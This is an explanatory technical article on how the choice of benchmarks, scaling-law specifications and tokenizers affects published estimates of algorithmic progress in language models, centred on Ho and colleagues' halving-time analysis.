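# How the choice of benchmarks and models affects estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

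## What the datasets contain and how a rate of progress is calculated from them

A language model is a machine learning system that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions fit a large body of text. These predictions have become far better since 2012. Some of the gain comes from using more computation for training. The rest comes from better methods, such as new architectures, better optimizers and cleaner data, which reach the same quality with less computation. Researchers call this reduction in computation algorithmic progress, and they usually express it as the fall over time in the training computation needed to reach a fixed score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calculates both this fall and the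 rise in capability when computation is held fixed.

The rate of progress matters for forecasts of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration, and finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer. That rate mainly concerns the compute needed to run models, but three of the four estimates behind it come from training. Published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly 2 to 6× per year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6× per year for modern models. Other papers give the time it takes for the required compute to halve. A halving time of T months corresponds to a saving of 2^(12/T) per year, so 2× per year is a halving time of 12 months and 6× is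 4.6 months.

### Scores and training compute

Researchers score a language model on a test set, which is text they keep out of its training data. They average the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. This average is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate perplexity with a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in the language. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", because it gives four of the five words a high probability. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so the corresponding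 losses are 1.10 and 0.64 nats, and a 10% fall in perplexity always lowers the loss by 0.105 nats.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

### The dataset of Ho and colleagues

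In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied these measures to more than a decade of published models. They looked for perplexities on Penn Treebank, a long-established test text, and on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, both built from Wikipedia articles. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. They kept only those for which they had the test perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. This left 231 models from 2012 to 2023, spanning more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. They then limited each paper to three models so that a few papers with many models would not dominate the fit, which removed about 50 more.

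One entry in NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of results, is for AWD-LSTM, a 2017 model with 24 million parameters and a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank test set, which is a loss of 4.05 nats. (An LSTM is a recurrent network, the dominant type of language model before the transformer architecture arrived in 2017.) The entry doesn't record how good the algorithm was, so the analyst has to infer that from how low the loss is given the model's size, training data and date.

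Ho and colleagues estimate from these entries that the compute required to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. At that rate, the compute required falls by a factor of 2.8 per year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models grows 5× per year.

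The most direct way to get a halving time is to pick a reference model, find later models that match its perplexity, and see how much less compute they used. Ho and colleagues tried this with two references, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and got halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months. They do not rely on this method because the result depends on the reference, and few later models both match a given reference and have known training compute. For their main estimate, they fit one equation to all the models at once.

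### From a scaling law to a halving time

A scaling law is an empirical formula for the loss of a model as a function of its size and training data. Ho and colleagues start from the "Chinchilla" law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. In that law, loss is the sum of a constant, a term that shrinks as parameters increase and a term that shrinks as data increase. They generally drop the constant (the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale would remove) because their data could not pin it down; a version that keeps it gives a similar halving time of 5.4 months. They then let both remaining terms shrink with the date of publication as well:

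L = A/N^α · exp(−α_year·t) + B/D^β · exp(−β_year·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A and B set the size of the two terms and have separate values for each test text. The scaling exponents α and β describe how quickly loss falls as parameters and data grow. The time coefficients α_year and β_year represent algorithmic progress by describing how quickly loss falls each year when parameters and data stay the same.

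To turn a time coefficient into a saving, move the time factor inside the power. The first term becomes A/[N·exp(α_year·t/α)]^α. A model published in year t thus has the same first term as a model from the reference date with exp(α_year·t/α) times as many parameters. Ho and colleagues call this larger number the effective parameters. It doubles when α_year·t/α reaches ln 2, and the same step works for data:

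T_N = (α/α_year) · ln 2

T_D = (β/β_year) · ln 2

Since compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, so

T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D) = ln 2 / (α_year/α + β_year/β)

The doubling time of effective compute, T_C, is also the halving time of the compute required.

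The published point estimates are α = 0.083, α_year = −0.001, β = 0.030 and β_year = 0.038. The yearly rates are −0.001/0.083 = −0.012 for parameters and 0.038/0.030 = 1.267 for data, which sum to 1.255. Dividing ln 2 by this sum gives a doubling time of 0.55 years, or about 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 6.1 months for this specification, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the calculated doubling time could be anywhere from 6.4 to 6.9 months. The rest of the gap probably arises because their figure is a median over fits to random resamples of the data (bootstrap fits), which can differ from the value at the point estimates.

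The combined rate of progress is much better determined than its division between parameters and data. The estimates above imply that all the progress was in the use of data and none in the use of parameters, but the 90% interval for α_year runs from −0.032 to 0.017, and resamples with a high α_year tend to have a low β_year.

### Why the headline is 8 months and not 6

The equation above is one of about 90 specifications that Ho and colleagues tried. Some let progress act only on parameters or only on data. Others give each test text its own rate of progress or let the scaling exponents change over time. Ho and colleagues compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting each specification to all models except one, predicting the loss of the missing model, and repeating this for every model. Several specifications predict about equally well. They chose their preferred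 specification because it has fewer coefficients and gives a single rate for all three texts, although its mean squared error is slightly higher than the lowest (about 0.048 against 0.042).

Because there was little basis for choosing among the specifications, Ho and colleagues also pooled the halving times from more than a dozen of them. The pooled median of 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5, is the source of the "approximately 8 months" in the abstract. The main text calls this a 95% interval, while the abstract and an appendix call it 90%. The 90% label is more likely right, since a footnote gives a wider interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same estimate. Their March 2024 preprint gave 8.4 months for the preferred specification, before they corrected errors in the data.

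The most quoted number from the work is an extrapolation of the pooled rate. At 7.5 months per halving, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, or a saving of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and they observed no saving as large as 10,000× in the dataset. The result is very sensitive to the halving time, since the same nine years give about 210,000× at 6.1 months and only 28× at 22.5 months.

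Using one factor for the whole period also assumes that an innovation is worth the same at every scale of training. But Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the team worked, warns in its summary that the benefit of an innovation depends on model scale, so the fitted equation is no guide to models with small compute budgets. Direct experiments at small scale support this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a total gain over LSTMs of about 7.9×, at a level of performance that a transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP. The 22,000× figure is best read as a restatement of the annual rate. It does not mean that anyone could have matched a 2014 model, or can match one now, with a 22,000th of its compute.

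### A time coefficient divided by a scaling exponent

In the formula for T_C, each contribution to the rate is a time coefficient divided by a scaling exponent, so the choice of data can distort the result through either one. If later models were tested under easier conditions than earlier ones, their losses would be too low for their date, and the time coefficient would be too high. The exponent can be wrong even if test conditions do not change over time. For instance, random errors in recorded model sizes tend to blur the relation between size and loss. This makes the fitted exponent too small, and dividing by it overstates the rate of progress.

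Because the exponents are small, modest errors in them can change the estimated halving time considerably. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.020 to 0.050. With the other three estimates held fixed, the low end gives a halving time of 4.4 months and the high end gives 11.1 months. Ho and colleagues got a more extreme result when they replaced parameters and data with a single term for total compute. The fitted exponent fell to 0.004, and the halving time was around 1 to 5 months. They rejected that specification as implausible, partly because it treats a one-parameter model with an enormous training set as equal to a balanced model with the same compute.

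### Converting a difference in perplexity into compute

Much of the criticism of these datasets concerns differences in perplexity unrelated to algorithms, such as those caused by a change in how the tester prepared the text. To judge whether a difference of 5% or 30% matters, one has to convert it into an equivalent change in compute. Ho and colleagues give no rule for this conversion, so the one below is calculated from their published estimates.

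Suppose loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) as compute grows. If an artefact lowers the loss from L to L − δ, the compute that would have had the same effect is larger by a factor of

k = (L/(L − δ))^(1/a)

For a 10% fall in perplexity, δ is 0.105. At a loss of 3 (a perplexity of about 20), this is a 3.5% fall in loss. The rest of the calculation depends on the exponent a, for which there are two candidates.

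Ho and colleagues say their estimates imply that loss scales roughly as C^(−1/20). With a = 1/20, a 10% fall in perplexity is equivalent to a 2.0× increase in compute. The fitted equation gives the other candidate for a. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when α times the first term equals β times the second. If developers maintain this balance as compute grows, both terms fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With α = 0.083 and β = 0.030, the exponent is 0.022, or about 1/45, and the same 10% fall is equivalent to a 5.0× increase in compute.

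| Fall in perplexity | Loss 3, a = 1/20 | Loss 3, a = 1/45 | Loss 4, a = 1/20 | Loss 4, a = 1/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4× | 2.2× | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 10% | 2.0× | 5.0× | 1.7× | 3.3× |
| 20% | 4.7× | 32× | 3.1× | 13× |
| 30% | 13× | 300× | 6.5× | 67× |

Only the smaller exponent, 0.022, agrees with the halving times. Under the same balance, the fitted time coefficients lower the loss by 2.8% per year. Dividing 0.028 by 0.022 recovers the rate of 1.255 per year and the halving time of 6.6 months, whereas dividing by 1/20 would give a halving time of 15 months. The 1/20 may simply describe the two exponents, which average 0.057.

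A separate estimate is also more consistent with an exponent of 1/45 than with 1/20. Ho and colleagues find that the transformer lowers loss by 5.4% compared with other architectures. They estimate its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement, at 9.6× (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). A 5.4% reduction in loss corresponds to a gain of 12× with an exponent of 1/45, but only 3× with an exponent of 1/20, which is outside the interval. The comparison is rough because the transformer estimate comes from a modified equation with its own coefficients.

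An artefact worth 5× biases the measured rate of progress when it affects late models but not early ones. Spread over nine years, it adds about 0.18 per year to the rate, enough to turn a true halving time of 7.7 months into the 6.6 calculated above. In a collection that covers only three years, it would add 0.54 per year. If the artefact instead lowers the perplexity of every model on a given text equally, the constants A and B absorb most of it and the rate barely changes.

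## Choosing the test text: Penn Treebank and WikiText

An estimate that runs from 2012 to 2023 needs a test that researchers used throughout those years, because few people rerun decade-old models on a new one. Ho and colleagues give this continuity as one reason for choosing long-established texts. Of their three texts, only Penn Treebank covers the whole period, since the two WikiText collections appeared in September 2016.

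### Penn Treebank

In 1993, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz published the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. Language modelers use its Wall Street Journal articles, in a simplified version that Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010. They put every word into lower case, replaced numbers with the letter N, removed punctuation, and replaced all but the 10,000 most frequent words with a single "unknown" marker, which makes up 4.8% of the text (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016, *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*). A model therefore gets credit for predicting that some rare word comes next, without having to predict which one.

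Merity and colleagues call Mikolov's version of the Penn Treebank unrealistic, mainly because it contains so few of the names and other rare words that matter in practice. But it is still in use, and *L2T-Hyena* (2025), a paper on a new architecture, reports results on it 15 years after it appeared.

### WikiText-2 and WikiText-103

Merity and colleagues built WikiText as a replacement for Penn Treebank. They took the 28,595 Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured" and removed sections that were mostly lists. They kept capital letters, punctuation and numbers, and replaced only words that occur fewer than three times. They also kept the remaining text of each article in order. The One Billion Word Benchmark, a larger collection of the time, shuffles its sentences, so a model tested on it cannot use earlier paragraphs.

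WikiText-103 has 28,475 training articles and WikiText-2 has 600. Both use the same 60 articles for validation (choosing a model's settings) and the same 60 for testing. The test files differ only in that more words are replaced with "unknown" in the WikiText-2 version.

| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wall Street Journal | Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
| In use since | 2010 | 2016 | 2016 |
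| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Unknown words | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Ho and colleagues give the typical WikiText-2 vocabulary size as roughly 22,000, but the dataset's creators report 33,278. The discrepancy does not affect the headline result, because the preferred equation has no term for vocabulary size.

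The treatment of rare words can noticeably change a model's score. If the percentages in the table hold for the test articles, WikiText-2 replaces 2.2 percentage points more of the words with the marker than WikiText-103 does. If a model's loss is 7 nats higher on a real rare word than on the marker, its average loss would be 0.15 nats lower on WikiText-2, which is a 14% lower perplexity on the same articles.

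### What old benchmarks cost

Both benchmarks test models on a narrow range of text. Penn Treebank scores come from articles in one newspaper, and WikiText scores come from 60 encyclopedia articles of about 4,000 tokens each. Neither contains conversation or a significant amount of program code, so a model that gets better at those will score better only if the improvement also helps with news or encyclopedia prose.

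Small training sets also lead researchers to put much of their effort into regularization, a family of techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its training text. One LSTM from 2014 has 66 million parameters, or 71 for every token in Penn Treebank's training text, and a network of that size can memorize the text. A common regularization technique is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

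The results that Merity and colleagues collect show how much this work helped. For the 2014 LSTM, going from 20 million to 66 million parameters lowered the perplexity from 82.7 to 78.4. An improved form of dropout then lowered the large model's perplexity to 75.2 with no added parameters. AWD-LSTM, the 2017 entry from NLP-progress quoted earlier (*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*), reached 57.3 with just over a third of the large model's parameters. With the exponent of 1/45 from the previous section, the fall from 78.4 to 57.3 is equivalent to about 29× more compute.

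These gains were real, but they depended on a shortage of data. A model that reads trillions of tokens about once each has little chance to memorize them, so the same techniques would save it far less compute. Early Penn Treebank results therefore probably overstate the compute savings for large training runs.

The third drawback is a lack of comparable recent scores. Researchers now often use these texts for small experiments on new architectures. *Harmonic* (2026), for example, trains three architectures on equal numbers of tokens and compares them on WikiText-103. Its transformer baseline has a perplexity of about 221 (7.79 bits per token) on sequences of 1,024 tokens. In 2016, ordinary LSTMs had perplexities between 96 and 101 on WikiText-2. The experiment does not aim for a record, so an analyst who treated its baseline as a typical 2026 model would conclude that algorithms had become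 worse.

For large recent models, analysts often have to run the test themselves, as Ho and colleagues did for 25 models. The test requires the probability that a model gives to each token, which companies selling access to their models often withhold. Many of these models have also trained on Wikipedia.

### Which results carry over to other texts

Losses measured on different texts can't be compared directly. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on three models, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, trained on Polish writing from before 1918. Each model's loss is 0.14 to 0.16 nats higher on text from the digital library Wolne Lektury than on the main test text. At a loss of 3, a difference of 0.15 nats is equivalent to about 10× in compute, so mixing losses from the two sources without a correction would give badly wrong estimates.

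The benefit of a larger model, however, was almost the same on both sources. On the main text, the loss fell by 0.196 nats from the smallest model to the middle one and by 0.232 nats from the middle one to the largest. Changing the source altered each drop by less than 0.01 nats. These differences are also much more precise than the losses themselves, because all three models were tested on the same passages and the difficulty of the passages cancels out. For the same reason, testing on only 60 articles is less of a problem than it looks, as long as every model is tested under the same conditions.

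The scaling exponent was less stable. A power law fitted to the three models has an exponent of 0.202 on the main test but 0.355 on a sample of twenty passages used during training. Three models are too few to determine the exponent well, but the gap shows how a small test sample could affect an estimate of progress. If the time coefficient stayed the same, dividing by 0.355 instead of 0.202 would lower the estimated rate by 43%.

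Comparisons between architectures can also carry over from one dataset to another. In *Harmonic*, the new architecture's advantage over the transformer on WikiText-103 grows from 1.7% at 1,024 tokens to 7.2% at 32,768 tokens, and the same pattern appears on enwiki8. But enwiki8 also comes from Wikipedia, so the agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of text.

An older experiment shows that the value of an innovation can depend heavily on the test text. Merity and colleagues introduced WikiText and a "pointer" mechanism, which lets an LSTM copy one of the preceding 100 words. They tested three networks of 20 to 21 million parameters on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2.

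| Network | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with variational dropout | 79.7 | 96.3 | 0.19 |
| LSTM with zoneout (a relative of dropout) | 80.6 | 100.9 | 0.22 |
| The zoneout LSTM with a pointer | 70.9 | 80.8 | 0.13 |

Adding the pointer to the zoneout LSTM lowered the loss by 0.13 nats on Penn Treebank and by 0.22 on WikiText-2. With the exponent of 1/45, these gains are equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.8 and 9.2. The gain is likely larger on WikiText-2 because copying helps most with rare words, which Penn Treebank mostly lacks. Better tuning for WikiText-2 can't explain the gap, since the team chose its settings on Penn Treebank and reused them.

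Ho and colleagues exclude cache models, which work in a similar way, so their estimate may not include this gain. But other methods that help with rare words or long passages should also look more valuable on WikiText than on Penn Treebank.

### One rate from three texts

In the preferred specification of Ho and colleagues, only the constants A and B differ between texts. The texts share the other coefficients, so these depend on how loss varies with size, data and date among the models tested on each text.

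This works if the constants capture only the difficulty of the test, which the estimates give some reason to doubt. Compared with WikiText-103, the fitted data term is 21% larger on Penn Treebank and 18% larger on WikiText-2 for the same amount of training data and the same date, though both 90% intervals just include zero difference. The WikiText-2 result is odd because WikiText-2 has the same test articles as WikiText-103 and a smaller vocabulary, which should make them easier to predict.

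The training sets may explain this, because about 85% of the models in the dataset trained on the benchmark's training set but not on its test set. Most models tested on WikiText-2 therefore had only 2 million tokens of benchmark text to learn from, compared with 103 million for WikiText-103. The separate constant can absorb part of the harm from the smaller training set, which would make the data exponent β too small and the estimated progress too fast.

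In the extreme case where the whole 18% came from the difference in training data, β would have to be 0.072 instead of 0.030. With the other coefficients unchanged, the halving time would rise from 6.6 to 16 months. This is not a serious alternative estimate, because a new fit would also change the other coefficients and 0.072 lies outside the 90% interval for β, but it does show that 6.6 months may be too short.

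Prediction tests do not clearly show whether the three texts need separate constants. The lowest error on held-out models is 0.0468 with separate constants and 0.0476 with shared constants.

### Letting the rate differ between texts

Another specification also gives each text its own time coefficients, and therefore its own halving time. Ho and colleagues say this adds two coefficients to the common-rate version, but their equations imply that it adds four.

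In the preprint, Ho and colleagues found that the two versions predicted held-out models equally well, with errors of 0.0486 for the common rate and 0.0485 for separate rates. After they corrected the data, the errors were 0.048 and 0.042, but they still described the performance as essentially equal.

How much better the separate rates predict depends on a technical setting. The fits include a penalty that pulls coefficients toward zero, and Ho and colleagues tried six strengths of it:

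| Penalty strength | Error, common rate | Error, separate rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0480 | 0.0441 |
| 0.001 | 0.0481 | 0.0429 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0484 | 0.0422 |
| 0.005 | 0.0468 | 0.0464 |
| 0.01 | 0.0468 | 0.0476 |
| 0.02 | 0.0470 | 0.0480 |

The quoted comparison uses a penalty of 0.0025, where the gap is widest. At 0.005 the gap almost disappears, and with stronger penalties the common rate does slightly better. Even at 0.0025 the gap is modest, with typical errors of 0.22 and 0.20 nats (the square roots of 0.048 and 0.042). Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, or 0.105 nats, so the typical error of either version is about two years of progress.

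Having fewer coefficients is a weak argument for the common rate, because testing on held-out models already penalizes a specification that fits noise. That protection is incomplete here because the dataset has up to three models per paper, and the errors of models from the same paper have a correlation of about 0.45. When the test leaves out one model, similar models from the same paper can remain in the fit, which may favor the more flexible specification. On balance, the results lean toward different rates for different texts, but they don't establish that the rates differ.

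Ho and colleagues do not report the separate rates, so the size of any difference is unclear. If the rates do differ, the common rate is an average that depends on how many models in the dataset were tested on each text. For example, halving times of 6 months on one text and 12 months on another would average to 8 months with equal weights. Adding more models tested on the first text would shorten the estimated halving time even if algorithms had not changed.

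Apparent differences between the texts may instead reflect differences between periods, because papers from before September 2016 could not report WikiText scores and the early trend therefore rests almost entirely on Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found much faster progress after the start of 2017 than before it, but only slight differences for the other years. The start of 2017 falls just after the release of WikiText and shortly before the introduction of the transformer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new texts from that of the new architecture using these data. Testing the same old and new models on all three texts would help show whether an innovation brings a larger gain on one text than on another at the same date.

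## Comparing perplexity between models with different tokenizers

Perplexity is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens differently, so two models' perplexities on the same test can be in different units. Early language models mostly predicted whole words or single characters. Nearly all current ones predict sub-words, which may be whole words or fragments such as "token" and "izer". The usual way to build a sub-word vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbors into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Splitting the same text into more tokens spreads the same total loss over more of them, which lowers perplexity without improving the model's predictions.

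### One text, three scores

Suppose a text has 1,000 words and 5,600 bytes (in English, a byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark). A model gives the whole text a negative log probability of 4,000 nats, and its tokenizer produces 1.3 tokens per word. The score then depends on what the tester divides by:

| Unit | Number of units | Nats per unit | Usual form of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
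| Word | 1,000 | 4.00 | Perplexity of 54.6 |
| Token | 1,300 | 3.08 | Perplexity of 21.7 |
| Byte | 5,600 | 0.71 | 1.03 bits per byte |

All three scores describe the same predictions. If T, W and B are the numbers of tokens, words and bytes in the test text, the conversions are

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(T/W)

bits per byte = (T/B) · (loss per token)/ln 2

perplexity per word = 2^((B/W) · bits per byte)

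The ratio T/W is an exponent and not a multiplier. Multiplying 21.7 by 1.3 gives 28.2, about half the correct value.

*Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) states the premise behind these formulas, that a test set contains the same amount of information however one segments it. In 2019 Sabrina Mielke published an often-cited note on the subject, prompted by a paper that claimed its results could not be compared with earlier work because the segmentation differed. In *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, a talk about this work, Mielke answers, "yes, you can compare perplexities, no, not like that". *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) follows the note and divides every model's total by the number of words.

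Models with different tokenizers can be compared by dividing each model's total loss on the same text by any denominator that is the same for all models. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* rescales the perplexities of 19 models to a common token count. Bits per byte is now a common choice, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare tokenizations on 18,523 documents, some from WikiText-103.

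The conversion is exact when the counts come from the test text itself, the tokenizer is lossless (the original text can be recovered from the tokens), and all models predict the same text, byte for byte. Testers also have to agree on what counts as a word. WikiText counts punctuation marks as separate words. If the text above has 150 punctuation marks, counting them as words lowers the perplexity per word from 54.6 to 32.4.

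Bits per character can mislead when researchers compare languages, even if the texts are translations of each other. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) point out that two sentences with the same meaning can still differ in how much information their wording carries. This problem hardly arises for Penn Treebank and WikiText, which are both in English.

### The size of the error on WikiText-103

*Megatron-LM* (2019) gives the token counts needed to convert perplexity from sub-words to words. It counts 245,566 original word-level tokens in the WikiText-103 test set, which its sub-word tokenizer turns into 270,329, or 1.10 per word. The paper sums the loss over all the sub-words and divides by the original word-level count. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) also reports its WikiText-103 results per word. Its tokenizer produced about 261,000 tokens from the same test set, or 1.06 per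 word.

A model with a perplexity of 20 per word would have a perplexity of 15.2 per token with the *Megatron-LM* tokenizer and 16.8 with the other one. Without conversion, its perplexity would look 24% or 16% too low.

Failing to convert per-token perplexity to per-word perplexity divides the loss by T/W. Under the first section's rule for turning perplexity into compute, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by (T/W)^(1/a), whatever the loss is. With the scaling exponent of 1/45 that fits the halving times of Ho and colleagues, 1.10 tokens per word is equivalent to about 75× more compute, and 1.06 to roughly 15×. With an exponent of 1/20, the factors are 6.8× and 3.4×. A tokenizer that splits only one word in ten can therefore create an apparent gain larger than the 9.6× that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer.

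### What conversion does not fix

Many older models have a closed vocabulary and replace every word outside it with an "unknown" marker. Their total loss is measured on the text with these markers and cannot be converted into the loss on the original text, because the models never assigned probabilities to the replaced words. A sub-word model can spell out any word, so if the tester restores the original words, it has to predict those too, including rare names.

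The size of this handicap depends on the share of unknown words. If the loss on a real rare word is 7 nats higher than on the marker, as assumed in the previous section, the 4.8% of unknown words in Penn Treebank lower a closed-vocabulary score by about 0.34 nats, which reduces perplexity by 29%. On WikiText-103, with 0.4% unknown words, the reduction is only about 3%. Since sub-word models came later, testing them on the original text and older models on the text with markers would make progress look slower than it was.

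Leaving the markers in place can cause the opposite error. A sub-word tokenizer may split the marker into several pieces, and the pieces after the first are nearly certain. These easy extra tokens lower the perplexity per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of words instead of tokens removes this advantage, because the easy tokens add almost nothing to the total.

Comparisons are also distorted because a sub-word vocabulary usually allows several ways to write the same text. A tokenizer might always split "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", but the model also gives some probability to "unh" followed by "appy". The true probability of the word is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences. Researchers normally count only the sequence the tokenizer produces, because summing over all of them is infeasible for a long text. The reported loss is therefore slightly too high. *Paloma*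 (2023), a benchmark that measures how well models fit many kinds of text, notes that this puts models with more possible sequences at a disadvantage. It recommends that researchers train with one fixed vocabulary or, if they can't, compare models in bits per byte.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue that testers should estimate the sum of a text's probability over all its possible tokenisations. For the older models GPT-2 and BLOOM, this usually improves the log probability by less than 0.5%, but by 1–2% on text that has long, complex words or is unlike the training data. With an exponent of 1/45, a 0.5% improvement is equivalent to 1.25× more compute, and a 2% improvement to 2.4×. The error from leaving out the other tokenisations is therefore usually far smaller than the error from mixing per-word and per-token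 scores.

*Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) raises the more basic objection that the conversion formula assumes a word's information is spread evenly over its pieces, when most of it is in the first few characters. It also argues that the formula does not account for the help a model gets from seeing the correct earlier pieces before predicting the next one.

Converting the total loss on a text is still valid despite both points. If a model gives "un" a probability of 0.1 and then "happy" a probability of 0.2, it has given "unhappy" a probability of 0.02. A word-level model would have to match that probability, regardless of which piece was harder to predict. The first piece helps the model predict the second, but the total already includes the loss on the first. The objection does apply if someone converts the loss on a few selected tokens instead of the whole text.

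### Whether bits per byte is neutral

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is not quite independent of the tokenizer, although researchers often describe it that way. They consider an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. Its loss per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so its perplexity equals the vocabulary size. That would be 10,000 with the Penn Treebank vocabulary and 267,735 with the WikiText-103 vocabulary.

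Bits per byte also differs between untrained models. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, untrained models with BPE tokenizers have the lowest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000. With vocabularies of 200,000, an untrained model using SuperBPE, a 2025 method whose tokens can span several words, scores 0.88 bits per byte lower than one using ordinary BPE.

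These differences arise because the tokenizer has learned from data. BPE turns common strings into single tokens, so picking tokens at random produces common strings more often than picking bytes at random would. A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of equal length has no such advantage, and untrained models that use it always score 8 bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo then prove that no score can have all of three attractive properties when the untrained models make different predictions:

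- Only the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score.
- Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models get the same score whatever their tokenizer.

Bits per byte has the first two properties but lacks the last. This is the right trade-off for measuring algorithmic progress, at least if one counts the tokenizer as part of the algorithm, because the aim is to measure how much compute a complete system needs to predict a text well, including any advantage from a good tokenizer. Perplexity per word has the same two properties, since it differs from bits per byte only in how it expresses the model's total loss on the text.

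An alternative is to take a model's loss and subtract that of a simple model that predicts each token only from its overall frequency. This "unigram-normalized" loss measures improvement over a baseline for the model's own tokenizer, so it measures something different from bits per character. Its supporters cited a correlation of 0.989 between the two across models of several sizes. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came almost entirely from larger models doing better on both measures, and that it fell to 0.057 once they controlled for model size. The two measures were also best at different vocabulary sizes. A high correlation across models of different sizes therefore does not show that two measures rank tokenizers the same way.

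A lower score in bits per byte also doesn't always mean better performance on tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one 24-layer network, each with a different tokenizer but trained on the same documents in the same order. Because lower bits per byte is better, a perfect match with task scores would be a correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.30 on a set of math problems, −0.28 and −0.22 on two coding tests, and +0.02 on a grammar test. These correlations are weak partly because the task scores were noisy, varying only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs.

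They also used 49 models and four multiple-choice tests to examine where the differences in bits per byte came from. Some of the bits needed to encode a correct answer go to replying with one of the listed options at all, and the rest go to choosing the right one. Most of the difference between tokenizers was in the first part, which doesn't affect accuracy. Small improvements in bits per byte from a new tokenizer are therefore weak evidence of a more capable model.

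### The shift from words to sub-words

Ho and colleagues list the switch to sub-word tokens among the inconsistencies in their data. They say it can lower perplexity by about 30% even when the architecture stays the same, and give as an example an LSTM from *Language Models with Transformers* (Wang, Li and Smola, 2019). They also say the switch may exaggerate algorithmic improvement from around 2018, when OpenAI released GPT, its first transformer language model.

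Wang and colleagues took a leading LSTM and replaced its word vocabulary with the sub-word vocabulary of either GPT or BERT, an early transformer from Google. They report that perplexity fell by 17.8 points with BERT's vocabulary and by 10.6 points with GPT's. These figures match averages over Penn Treebank and WikiText-2:

| Vocabulary of the LSTM | Average perplexity | Fall | Tokens per word that would explain the fall |
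|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 57.9 | | |
| BERT sub-words (30,000) | 40.1 | 31% | 1.10 |
| GPT sub-words (40,000) | 47.3 | 18% | 1.05 |

Wang and colleagues describe the new scores as perplexities of sub-word models and mention no conversion to words, so the comparison appears to be between a per-token score and a per-word score. The last column shows that a little splitting would be enough to produce the whole effect. If BERT's tokenizer also cut the "unknown" marker into four pieces, the markers alone would give about 1.11 tokens per word on average over the two texts. Most of the 30% is therefore probably due to the change of units, and prediction may not have improved at all.

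Mixing such scores with older ones can badly distort a comparison. The best Penn Treebank score in the same paper is 31.3, from a large BERT-based model with added LSTM layers, compared with 57.3 for AWD-LSTM in 2017. But the LSTM with BERT's vocabulary reaches 38.0, which accounts for about two thirds of the fall in loss. Some of that two thirds is real improvement, because this LSTM also has a better output layer than AWD-LSTM.

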